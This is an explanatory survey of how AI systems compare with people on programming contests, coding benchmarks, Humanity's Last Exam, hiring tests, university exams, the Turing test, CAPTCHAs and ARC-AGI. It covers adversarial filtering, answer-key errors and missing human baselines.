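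Other organizers have accepted AI agents and tried to find problems where human direction still helps. The ICFP Programming Contest, an annual event linked to a conference on functional programming, ran for three days in July 2026. Royalty (2026), in *I'm running a programming contest*, explains that the organizers did not want an agent running unattended for 72 hours to win. So they invented a programming language in which programs are two-dimensional drawings and small figures execute the instructions by walking across them. The language could not have been in any model's training data, and programming in it depends heavily on spatial reasoning.

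ISUCON, a Japanese contest, is closer to ordinary software work. Teams of up to three have eight hours to speed up a working but slow web service. The 2026 contest placed no limits on AI use. One of the problem setters, whywaita, writes in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (2026) that many people who had practiced by giving agents past problems reported quickly beating the original winning scores. The setters worried that whoever spent the most on agents would win.

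They responded by putting important information outside the source code. The service, a photo-sharing site, ran on servers in three simulated regions, and every message between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds. Contestants had to read the server logs to identify abusive users, and most of the stored data was visible only on the machines. An agent that saw only the code could spend hours speeding up the wrong part. Someone had to work out what was slowing the service down and tell the agent, or at least tell it where to look.

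The setters designed the problem to reward human judgment, but that doesn't prove it did. The organizers could test this by entering an agent working alone and comparing its score with those of the 662 teams that completed at least one scored run. Even if people scored higher, part of their lead would come from the choice of problem, as with adversarial filtering. The AtCoder organizers had also picked a problem to suit people, but that didn't keep the finalists ahead of AI.

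### Changes to maintained software

A contest program has to work once, on inputs the problem statement describes completely. Requests to change maintained software are often vague, and the change has to fit into code that other people wrote, leave everything else working and remain understandable to whoever edits it next. This makes the work harder to grade automatically, as the history of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows.

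SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real bug report or feature request that someone later resolved. The model receives the report and the project's code as it was before the fix, and edits the code. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group failed on the old code and passed after the human fix, so it checks whether the problem is gone. The second group passed both before and after, so it checks whether the model has broken anything. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

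This works well when the tests check only the behavior requested in the report. Suppose a user reports that a function crashes when given an empty list. The human fix makes the function return an error message, and the hidden test checks for the exact wording of that message. A model that fixes the crash equally well but words the message differently fails. OpenAI had software developers screen the tasks for such faults before it released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but many remained.

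In February 2026, when the best models were solving about 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark gives two reasons, which are contamination and the many tests in OpenAI's audit that rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but a model that remembers the original fix may also pass a faulty test by reproducing the exact wording it requires. Near the top of the scale, a gain of a few points could therefore reflect better memory as easily as better programming.

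New problems and better tests would fix these faults, but passing tests is only part of what maintainers want. They may reject a working change because it duplicates existing code, is hard to read or will cause trouble later. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched on October 27, 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them into the project. This standard is closer than a test result to the decision that matters in practice, but it is less clear-cut because two maintainers can disagree about the same change.

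Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode in November 2026, the highest score in Anthropic's own comparison. Maintainers also reject plenty of changes written by people, so the remaining 50.9 points don't measure a human lead. To measure one, researchers would need to give programmers the same tasks under stated conditions and grade their changes the same way, ideally without telling the graders who wrote each change. No such baseline appears to have been published for FrontierCode or SWE-bench Verified.

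A skilled programmer who had never seen the code and had one afternoon would probably score below 100% on SWE-bench Verified. People did resolve every original report, but the benchmark includes only resolved reports, and the people who resolved them often knew the project well and could take as long as they liked. The faulty tests would also reject some of the programmer's correct solutions.

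## Humanity's Last Exam and other expert question sets

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 academic questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the AI models of 2024. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires a translation of the Palmyrene text on a Roman tombstone. The best model scored 8% on the full set in early 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026. No one appears to have published a human score, so it is much less clear how people compare.

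### GPQA, an earlier test with a human baseline

Scores had already risen in the same way on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. The researchers did test people on the questions. Experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the question's field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized afterward. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing gives 25%. The best system based on GPT-4 scored 39%, 26 points below the experts.

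In September 2024, OpenAI tested people with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the original experts had agreed and which most outsiders had answered incorrectly. The PhD holders averaged about 70%, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 77%. Experts had held their lead for less than a year. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy test.

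### How the exam was made

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, created Humanity's Last Exam because models were matching or exceeding human scores on tests such as GPQA. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the exam's paper published in Nature, describes how the exam was created.

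Each question in Humanity's Last Exam had to have a single short answer that a program could grade and that a quick web search would not find. The organizers excluded questions that were open-ended or depended on interpretation. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and 14% include an image.

The organizers first ran each submitted question through several leading AI models and rejected it if the models could solve it. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding more answer choices.

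Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, which left about 6,000 candidates. Organizers and expert reviewers chose the final set from these and kept some questions private. Reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

The best 50 questions earned their contributors $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a coauthor of the paper. Contributors therefore had an incentive to write questions that models failed, and the short reviews made it likely that some wrong answers would get through.

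The exam had 3,000 questions when it was released in January 2025. The organizers then paid people to report errors and removed questions that AI search tools could easily answer, replacing some from a reserve. This left the current 2,500 questions.

### Scores and their conditions

| Date | Best model in the comparison | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | Full set, no tools |
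| 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 25.3% | Full set, no tools |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 40.4% | Text-only questions, average of five runs |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 55.5% | 2,158 text-only questions, independent test |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 74.2% | With tools, reported by Anthropic |

The table shows a large rise, but the test conditions also change, so the difference between two neighboring rows may not reflect progress alone. Web search lets a model look up facts it doesn't know, and running code lets it do long calculations. These tools probably account for part of the gap between the last two rows.

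Ignoring the conditions can even make progress seem to reverse. In May 2026, LLM Stats' ranking *Humanity's Last Exam* listed Claude Mythos Preview first, with 64.7%. In August, Artificial Analysis gave 55.5% as the highest score in its own tests. The two rankings covered different models under different test conditions, so the lower score does not mean AI became worse. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists partly because other rankings mix scores for the full exam with scores for the text-only questions, or leave out models that use tools.

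Contamination could also have raised the later scores, because the questions and answers have been public since early 2025. Public availability doesn't guarantee a higher score, though, since Claude Sonnet 4 came out after the exam and scored 7.8%, no better than o1. The organizers can check for contamination by comparing a model's score on the public questions with its score on their private ones.

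The organizers wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do research independently. A high score also wouldn't show that a model is reliable on easy questions, which *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests.

### What the filter does to the scores

The organizers acknowledged that the low scores at launch came partly from the adversarial filtering. Such filtering can lower models' scores substantially even if people and models are equally good at the subject.

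Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions, and a model and a group of experts would each get 60% right. The model always solves 50% of the questions, solves another 20% on half of its tries, and never solves the remaining 30%. The experts' accuracy is the same on the questions the model often misses as on the rest. Suppose also that the answer key is wrong for 50 questions, which are otherwise typical.

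The organizers run the model once and keep the questions it gets wrong. Of the 950 questions with a correct key, they keep the 285 that the model never solves and 95 of the 190 that it solves half the time, for a total of 380. They also keep all 50 questions with a wrong key, because the key marks the model's right answers as wrong. Questions with a wrong key therefore make up 11.6% of the 430 kept, compared with 5% before filtering.

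| Questions | Model | Experts | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, correct key | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| The 430 kept, first run | 0% | 53% | 53 |
| The same 430, second run | 11% | 53% | 42 |
| The same 430, second run, corrected key | 18% | 60% | 42 |

The filter turns a tie into a 53-point human lead. The model's score then rises from 0% to 18% even though the model hasn't changed. It gains 11 points from retrying questions it had missed by bad luck, and 7 more when the organizers correct the answer key. The experts still lead by 42 points because the test leaves out every question that the model reliably answers correctly.

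The real exam was filtered against several models, which should leave fewer questions that a model missed by chance. But contributors could keep changing a question until the models failed, which has the opposite effect. The organizers reported that models scored above zero partly because their answers vary between runs, and warned against treating small gains near zero as progress.

GPT-4o scored only 2.7% in the first results. Guessing blindly on the multiple-choice questions would earn up to about 5% on the whole exam, since they make up 24% of it and have at least five options each. GPT-4o did worse than guessing because the organizers' filter had kept multiple-choice questions on which models tended to choose wrong answers.

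However, the exam was also hard for models that weren't used to filter the questions. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 after the organizers had collected the questions, scored 8.5% on the text-only ones. Models of that generation evidently shared many weaknesses. Chance can explain scores of a few percent, but not most of the later rise to 74.2%.

### Wrong and disputed answers

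In 2025, FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's text-only biology and chemistry questions. It concluded that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. The audit combined human and AI review, and FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

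The exam's makers replied with their own review, in which several experts looked at each question. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the official answer on 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions. Counting every question that drew even one objection raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of how many answers are wrong, since a specialist may object to an answer only because they don't know the evidence for it, while another specialist does. The makers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating.

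In *HLE-Verified*, a larger audit from the Chinese company Alibaba, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because they could not settle whether the question or its answer was sound. Many corrections changed only the written solution that accompanies an answer, which has no effect on scores, so the audit doesn't show that three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

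One error was in a question about a method for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another decides whether to accept each word. The question was what share of the drafted words would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. In theory the answer is exactly 1, because both steps use the same probabilities, but that answer would have been marked wrong. The official answer was less than 1, on the grounds that different hardware routines round numbers slightly differently.

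Zhai and colleagues then tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The models' scores rose by about 8 to 12 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed. The ratio of the two gains suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had changed in a way that could affect scores.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
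|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

After the corrections, all seven models scored higher on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole, as we would expect from the worked example. Many of these questions had probably passed the filter because their original answers were wrong, and were no harder than the questions it had rejected.

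Another possible explanation is that the auditors used AI models to help find errors and suggest corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but the process may still have led them to notice more errors where models disagreed with the answer key than where models agreed with it. Some corrected answers may also be ones that models prefer. Alibaba develops its own models, although they gained about as much as the others.

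The errors also affected the exam's measure of calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Models state their confidence in each answer, and at launch they were often very confident in answers marked wrong. The organizers took this as evidence that models fail to recognize their limits. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% after the corrections, because some of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were right.

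The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge, and that models get one try at each without tools. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% under these conditions. That score can't be compared directly with Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% on the original exam, because the models, the questions and the access to tools all differ.

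Errors in the answer key also limit scores on the original exam. If the official answers to about 15% of the questions were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 85%. Disputed answers aren't always wrong, so the real limit may be higher. A model that scored well above that limit would probably have learned some of the official mistakes. A score of 74.2% may therefore be closer to saturation than it looks.

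### The claim that experts score about 90%

Neither version of the exam's paper reports a human score, despite a common claim that human experts score about 90%, which would still put them well ahead of the best model. The Nature version refers to a gap between AI and "the expert human frontier" but measures only AI performance. A commercial guide to the exam by IntuitionLabs also notes that the study does not directly measure an overall human score.

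The figure may have come from another test. The Nature version says in its opening that AI models score above 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A careless reader could mistake this for a human score on the new exam. Another possible source is "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU. It estimated that experts would score 89.8% on that test, based partly on how the best human candidates did on real exams, but MMLU's questions are much easier. Neither explanation is certain, but the claim does not appear to be based on any measurement.

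Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred subjects, so no single person could plausibly score 90%. Mathematics is the largest category, with 41% of the questions. A mathematician who answered 90% of those correctly and could only guess at the rest, getting about 5% of them right, would score about 40% overall (0.41 × 90% + 0.59 × 5%). This estimate is generous, since mathematicians specialize too, and the teams in Epoch AI's FrontierMath contest solved only 19% of their problems on average. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 40.4% on the text-only questions, so the best models have probably been ahead of any individual since then.

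A score of 90% makes more sense for a large panel in which each question goes to a specialist in its subject. If the specialists had written the questions themselves, they would score close to 100%, but only because the answer key would be their own answers. Specialists who hadn't seen the questions would probably do much worse. On GPQA, experts answering questions in their own fields scored 65%, and the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are often about narrower topics. The panel's specialists would also lose points wherever the key is wrong, so it is unclear whether they would still beat the best models. To find out, researchers would have to recruit specialists in dozens of fields and give them the same tools as the models.

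## Tests meant for people: hiring tasks, university exams and the Turing test

Employers and universities write tests to measure people, unlike Humanity's Last Exam, which researchers wrote to measure AI systems. Tests for people can stop working when an AI system does as well as the best candidate, because a good answer no longer shows that the candidate is good at the work. Anthropic has redesigned one of its hiring tests twice for this reason. Markers at the University of Reading missed 94% of the AI-written exam answers that researchers secretly submitted alongside real students' answers. In a 2025 Turing test, people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than they chose the actual human.

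### Anthropic's test for performance engineers

In late 2023, Anthropic was short of performance engineers, who make its programs run faster on the specialized chips that train and run AI models. So Tristan Hume, who now helps lead the team, spent two weeks designing a take-home test for candidates. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Hume reports that over 1,000 people had completed the test and that it had helped the company hire dozens of engineers.

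Candidates get a working but slow program for an imaginary chip, which Hume simulated in software. They must make the program do the same calculation in fewer clock cycles, the chip's basic units of time. The chip can carry out several operations in one cycle, and some operations handle eight numbers at once, so much of the work is keeping every part of the chip busy. As in AtCoder's heuristic contests, any valid program gets a score and can nearly always be improved.

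The original time limit was four hours. Hume avoided problems that depend on a single insight and made the task deep enough that even strong candidates would not finish. Anthropic normally asks people not to use AI on take-home tests, but it allowed AI on this one because engineers use it at work.

Hume considers the test predictive and cites an early candidate who scored far above everyone else and, once at Anthropic, found a way around a software bug that was delaying a launch. That is only one case, and because employers rarely learn how rejected candidates would have done, it is hard to know how many good engineers the test missed.

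### Two versions that Claude beat

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had not yet released, then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. After that, the test could identify only the very best candidates.

Hume started a second version of the task from the point where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle. He also added new features to the simulated chip and removed a part of the task that Claude had already solved. The time limit fell to two hours, mainly because finding a free half-day was delaying applications by weeks. The shorter limit probably helped the models, since people typically spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem.

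The second version of the test lasted several months before Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour. The model stopped there because it concluded, as most people do, that the speed of the chip's memory ruled out further gains. After Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way around this limit, and at two hours it had matched the best human result for that time limit.

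The hint makes that session a poor comparison, but Anthropic also tested the model more formally. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model scored higher than any candidate ever had in two hours. It made several attempts in parallel and kept the best. Candidates can also measure cycle counts and keep their best version, but they can't work on several at once.

The best candidate had relied heavily on Claude 4, so this human baseline is a person with AI help. That candidate's program took about 1,790 cycles, while Claude Opus 4 working alone had only got down to 2,164 after many hours. A very good engineer could therefore add a lot to a model of that generation, but the next major model matched the candidate's result on its own.

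### Looking for a problem that Claude could not solve

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume expected a ban to be hard to enforce, and thought that people who contribute to the team's work alongside AI should be able to show their worth in a test that allows it. Another suggestion was to pass only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. But Claude works so fast that a candidate trying to direct it might never catch up, and the best strategy could be to sit back and watch.

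Hume instead tried a new problem, based on one of his harder tasks at Anthropic. Candidates had to rearrange a table of data without different parts of the chip getting in each other's way. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole calculation instead of the data, which Hume had not thought of. He changed the problem to rule this out, and the model found the best solution only after he gave it more time to think. Hume thinks it succeeded because engineers have struggled with this kind of problem on many types of chip, which gave the model plenty of examples to learn from.

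For the third version, Hume looked for something with few examples. He wrote puzzles, inspired by a series of programming games, that candidates must solve in as few instructions as possible, using a tiny and very restrictive instruction set. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried. He then added more, and colleagues who were less familiar with the puzzles confirmed that people could still outperform the model.

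The new test resembles the job less than the old one. Hume regrets this, but writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." Performance engineers at Anthropic now spend much of their time debugging difficult problems, designing systems, checking that they work correctly and simplifying code that Claude wrote. These skills are hard to score objectively in two hours, especially when candidates don't know the company's systems. Familiar technical problems are easier to score, but models have seen them most often.

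Hume reports that scores on the puzzles agree well with the quality of candidates' previous work, though he gives no figures. The test has many separate puzzles, so one unlucky mistake should matter less. However, he kept the puzzles because Claude Opus 4.5 failed them, which is a form of adversarial filtering, and a newer model may not share its weaknesses. Anthropic does not appear to have published results for later models on this version.

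### What unlimited time changed

With no time limit, the best people were still ahead of Claude in January 2026. Many candidates had kept working after their four hours were up because they enjoyed the problem, and the strongest of these submissions included programs for optimizing other programs. Anthropic then released the original test as an open challenge, with the second version's simplified chip. In the instructions, Anthropic (2026) described the best human solution as substantially better than any of Claude's, but did not give the human solution's score.

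| Solver | Time | Clock cycles (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program, second version | – | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Best candidate, with AI help | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extra computing | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extra computing | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved setup | Many hours | 1,363 |
| Best human solution as of January 2026 | No limit | Well below 1,363 |
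| Battistela, with some AI help | No limit | 1,158 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

Claude Opus 4.5 improved by only 92 cycles in another nine and a half hours of work. As in *PaperBench*, most of the progress came early.

The memory obstacle helps explain why extra time is useful. The program takes 256 numbers through a branching tree of stored values for 16 rounds. In each round, it looks up the value at a number's current position, combines it with the number, and uses the result to choose the left or right branch. The chip handles the numbers in groups of eight, but it must load a value for each number separately because the eight may be at different places in the tree. That makes 4,096 loads (256 × 16), and the chip can do two per cycle, so the program seems to need at least 2,048 cycles.

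Claude Opus 4's score is just above this apparent limit, and every later score is below it. Near the top of the tree there are only a few possible values, so a program can load them once and choose among them without going back to memory. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a blog post from about two weeks after the release, explains that this can usefully replace more than 280 of the 512 group lookups. The remaining 232 or fewer need at most 928 cycles of loading, so a total below 1,000 is possible. But each replacement adds work for other parts of the chip, so the hard part is balancing the load in every cycle, and a person with two hours has little time to search for that balance.

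The post calls the challenge an acceptable stand-in for real work on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, but says it is better without a time limit. It also lists well-known difficulties that the simulated chip lacks, such as instructions that take more than one cycle.

Entrants in the open challenge soon passed Claude Opus 4.5. Battistela's *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* describes a solution of 1,158 cycles, which ranked 32nd on a public leaderboard at the time. Language models helped with some of the algebra, so scores like this one don't measure what people can do unaided. Anthropic also found that none of the solutions below 1,300 cycles it received on the first day were valid.

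By July 2026, the leaderboard also showed 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5, from a single four-hour run. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* warns that such runs may not be repeatable. Entrants had been publishing their methods for months, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Even so, the claim that people win given enough time now needs new evidence. Anthropic has kept the best human score from January secret, so these figures don't show whether Claude Fable 5 has beaten it.

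### Other hiring tests

Other employers have had the same problem. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes a new take-home test that Claude Opus 4.5 solved almost on the first attempt, soon after the company wrote it. A coding tool could solve most of the tasks in Elicit's two-year-old interview within a couple of minutes. Elicit compares this to a treadmill, because a test just too hard for current models needs replacing when the next ones come out.

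In October 2026, Felix Rieseberg, an Anthropic manager who has led engineering on several Claude products, announced that his team had dropped coding interviews, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). The decision covers one team and is separate from Hume's test. Rieseberg expects it to help junior engineers because they will no longer be turned down for failing to recite algorithms from memory, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic团队宣布取消编程面试* (2026).

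Anthropic's own employment data are less encouraging for junior engineers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior roles made up a shrinking share of the technical positions the company was hiring for. Hiring managers also put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise. Autonomy and judgment have no simple measure like a cycle count, so employers may rely more on interviewers' impressions or on a candidate's past work, which junior applicants have less of.

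### AI-written answers in university exams

Universities faced this problem earlier, because many had moved exams online during the COVID-19 pandemic and kept them there. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) examined whether markers at the University of Reading would notice answers written entirely by AI. In the summer of 2023, the researchers submitted 63 sets of answers from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on behalf of 33 invented students taking exams in five undergraduate psychology modules. Real students made 1,134 submissions, so the AI answers were about 5% of the total.

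Students took these exams at home without supervision. Some exams required four short answers within two and a half hours, and others required one essay within eight hours. The rules prohibited AI. The markers didn't know about the study, though most knew that students might use AI. The university had given them general guidance on spotting misconduct.

Markers flagged four of the 63 AI submissions for any kind of suspected misconduct, which left 94% undetected. Only two of the four flags mentioned AI. The undetected AI submissions earned grades just over five percentage points higher on average than real students' work, or about half a British degree class. Only 16% of the real submissions scored above the median AI submission in the same module.

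The exception was the one final-year module, where the AI submissions scored lower than most students' work. Scarfe and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have struggled with more abstract reasoning. But that module had only three AI submissions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

The 94% figure only partly measures how well the markers could tell AI work from students' work. A full measure would also include how often they wrongly suspected honest students, which nobody could calculate because some of the students had probably used AI too. For the same reason, the students' grades are not a clean human baseline.

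Automatic detectors were not a good solution. Scarfe and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew its own detector, which had caught only 26% of AI-written text, and that detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often than native ones. Even a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 11 of the 1,134 real submissions if all of them were honest.

### Supervised, oral and process-based assessment

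The simplest remedy, according to Scarfe and colleagues, is to bring students back into supervised exam rooms. Supervision makes it more likely that the answers are the student's own, so the exam can still rank students even if a model would get full marks. Chess tournaments still rank human players for the same reason, decades after Deep Blue. But supervision does little for coursework, which students write over several weeks. Online exams are also cheaper to run and easier for students who have trouble getting to campus.

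Many universities had hoped to solve the problem with more realistic assignments. Scarfe and colleagues object that realism and supervision are separate, since an unsupervised assignment can closely resemble professional work and still be trivial for AI. Anthropic's experience supports them, because Hume's most realistic problems were the ones Claude solved.

In an oral exam, the examiner can ask questions that depend on what the student has just said. The examiner can also ask why an essay uses one source and not another, and a student who did not do the work will often struggle to answer. Oral exams take much more staff time than marking scripts, and they only work if the examiner knows that the student is answering unaided. A live video call doesn't guarantee that, since Elicit has met job candidates who used AI in real time to answer screening questions.

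Process-based assessment looks at how someone reached an answer, including how they chose their tools and checked the result. The third version of Hume's test does some of this. It comes without debugging tools, so candidates have to decide whether to build their own, with or without AI. Elicit also values the ability to review AI-written code properly, and notices when candidates lack it. These approaches measure how well a person works with AI, while a supervised exam measures what the person can do alone. A student may be good at one and poor at the other, so a university needs to decide which a degree should certify.

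### The Turing test

Unlike the markers at Reading, the interrogator in a Turing test is trying to tell people and machines apart. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. The interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to seem human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. Before 2025, machines had done badly in this three-party form, and interrogators had identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

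Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, none chosen for expertise in AI. The participants took turns as interrogator and witness. In each game, the interrogator talked to a human witness and an AI witness at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The final data covered 1,023 games.

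GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 each played under two sets of instructions. In one, the researchers told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information, such as recent news. In the other, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who is interested in internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the study included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o without a persona.

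| Machine witness | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A machine that was indistinguishable from a person would score about 50%, but so would any machine if the interrogators were guessing. ELIZA's low score shows that they weren't only guessing. GPT-4.5's 73% is based on 254 games, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so its lead over 50% is too large to be explained by chance. It scored well above 50% with both the students (69%) and the online workers (76%).

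The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, which raises the question of whether the model or the people who wrote its instructions should get the credit. Jones and Bergen think the distinction matters little, since developers could train a model to behave this way without such instructions. They chose the persona because it did best in a pilot study, but the 73% comes from new games played after that choice, so the selection did not inflate it.

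A score above 50% means that GPT-4.5's persona matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real people did. About 61% of games included small talk, while only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators tended to be more accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI system to be so rude.

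The test is therefore a poor measure of intelligence. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA but did no better. Even as a measure of imitation, the result applies only to short chats with untrained judges. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer conversations, expert interrogators or rewards for correct answers might restore the human advantage. But knowing more about language models did not consistently help the participants, so it is unclear how much difference expertise would make.

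### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a Turing test with a program as the judge. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart." Websites use CAPTCHAs to keep out automated visitors, and for years they asked people to read distorted letters or pick out objects in photographs, which almost everyone could do but software could not. As software got better at reading text and recognizing images, these tasks became much less effective at telling people from programs.

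Making CAPTCHA puzzles harder helps only up to a point. A hiring test can be hard enough that most people fail, since the employer wants the best candidates, but a CAPTCHA has to let in nearly every person, including people with poor eyesight and people in a hurry. Its human baseline is therefore close to the weakest user's score, and harder puzzles start to turn people away long before software can match the best human solvers. If 90% of people and 90% of programs pass a puzzle, a pass doesn't help the website tell them apart. Many websites now rely less on puzzles and more on other evidence, such as a visitor's behavior on the site.

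## Puzzles and games built to be easy for people: ARC-AGI

Like CAPTCHAs, the ARC-AGI benchmarks were designed to be easy for people and hard for programs, but their purpose is to measure how well AI systems learn something new. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, has since released two more. AI systems took about five years to reach a human baseline on the first version, about a year on the second and less than six months on the third. As of December 2026, the best systems also outperform people on the third, provided they can keep their earlier reasoning from one move to the next.

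### Learning efficiency

Chollet explained the idea behind the series in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task known in advance is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can build knowledge of the task into a system or train it on an almost unlimited number of examples. The system may then do very well at that task and fail at slightly different ones. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, someone who plays decent chess after 50 games is a better learner than a program that needs 50 million, even if the program ends up stronger.

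A fair comparison between people and AI has to limit the advantage of prior knowledge, so ARC-AGI tasks rely only on what developmental psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals and that shapes have an inside and an outside. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) states that children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four. The tasks contain no words or learned symbols such as arrows.

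In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each task is a puzzle made of colored grids. The solver sees a few examples, each pairing an input grid with the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. Suppose that in one example, a red square near the top of the input appears on the bottom row of the output. In another, a blue block and a green bar both move straight down, and the bar lands on the block. The rule is that objects fall until something stops them. The solver then gets a new input, with a yellow bar in midair above a gray block, and has two tries to produce the whole output grid, with the bar resting on the block. People see the grids in color, while models usually receive them as rows of numbers, with one number for each color.

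### ARC-AGI-1: five years to reach people

Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI. They are a very small sample, and the foundation has said little about who they were. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on a public evaluation set.

AI systems improved slowly at first. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the winner of a 2020 contest solved 20% of the private tasks. The winning program tried many combinations of ready-made grid operations until one reproduced the examples. The entrants' combined solutions covered 49% of the tasks, mostly through similar methods, so brute force could solve nearly half of the benchmark. Language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score rose only to about 34%.

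In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. Unlike earlier language models, o3 reasoned at length about each puzzle before answering. Its higher score was below those of the two original testers but above the online workers' average, although the workers had attempted different tasks. A version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% with a medium amount of reasoning.

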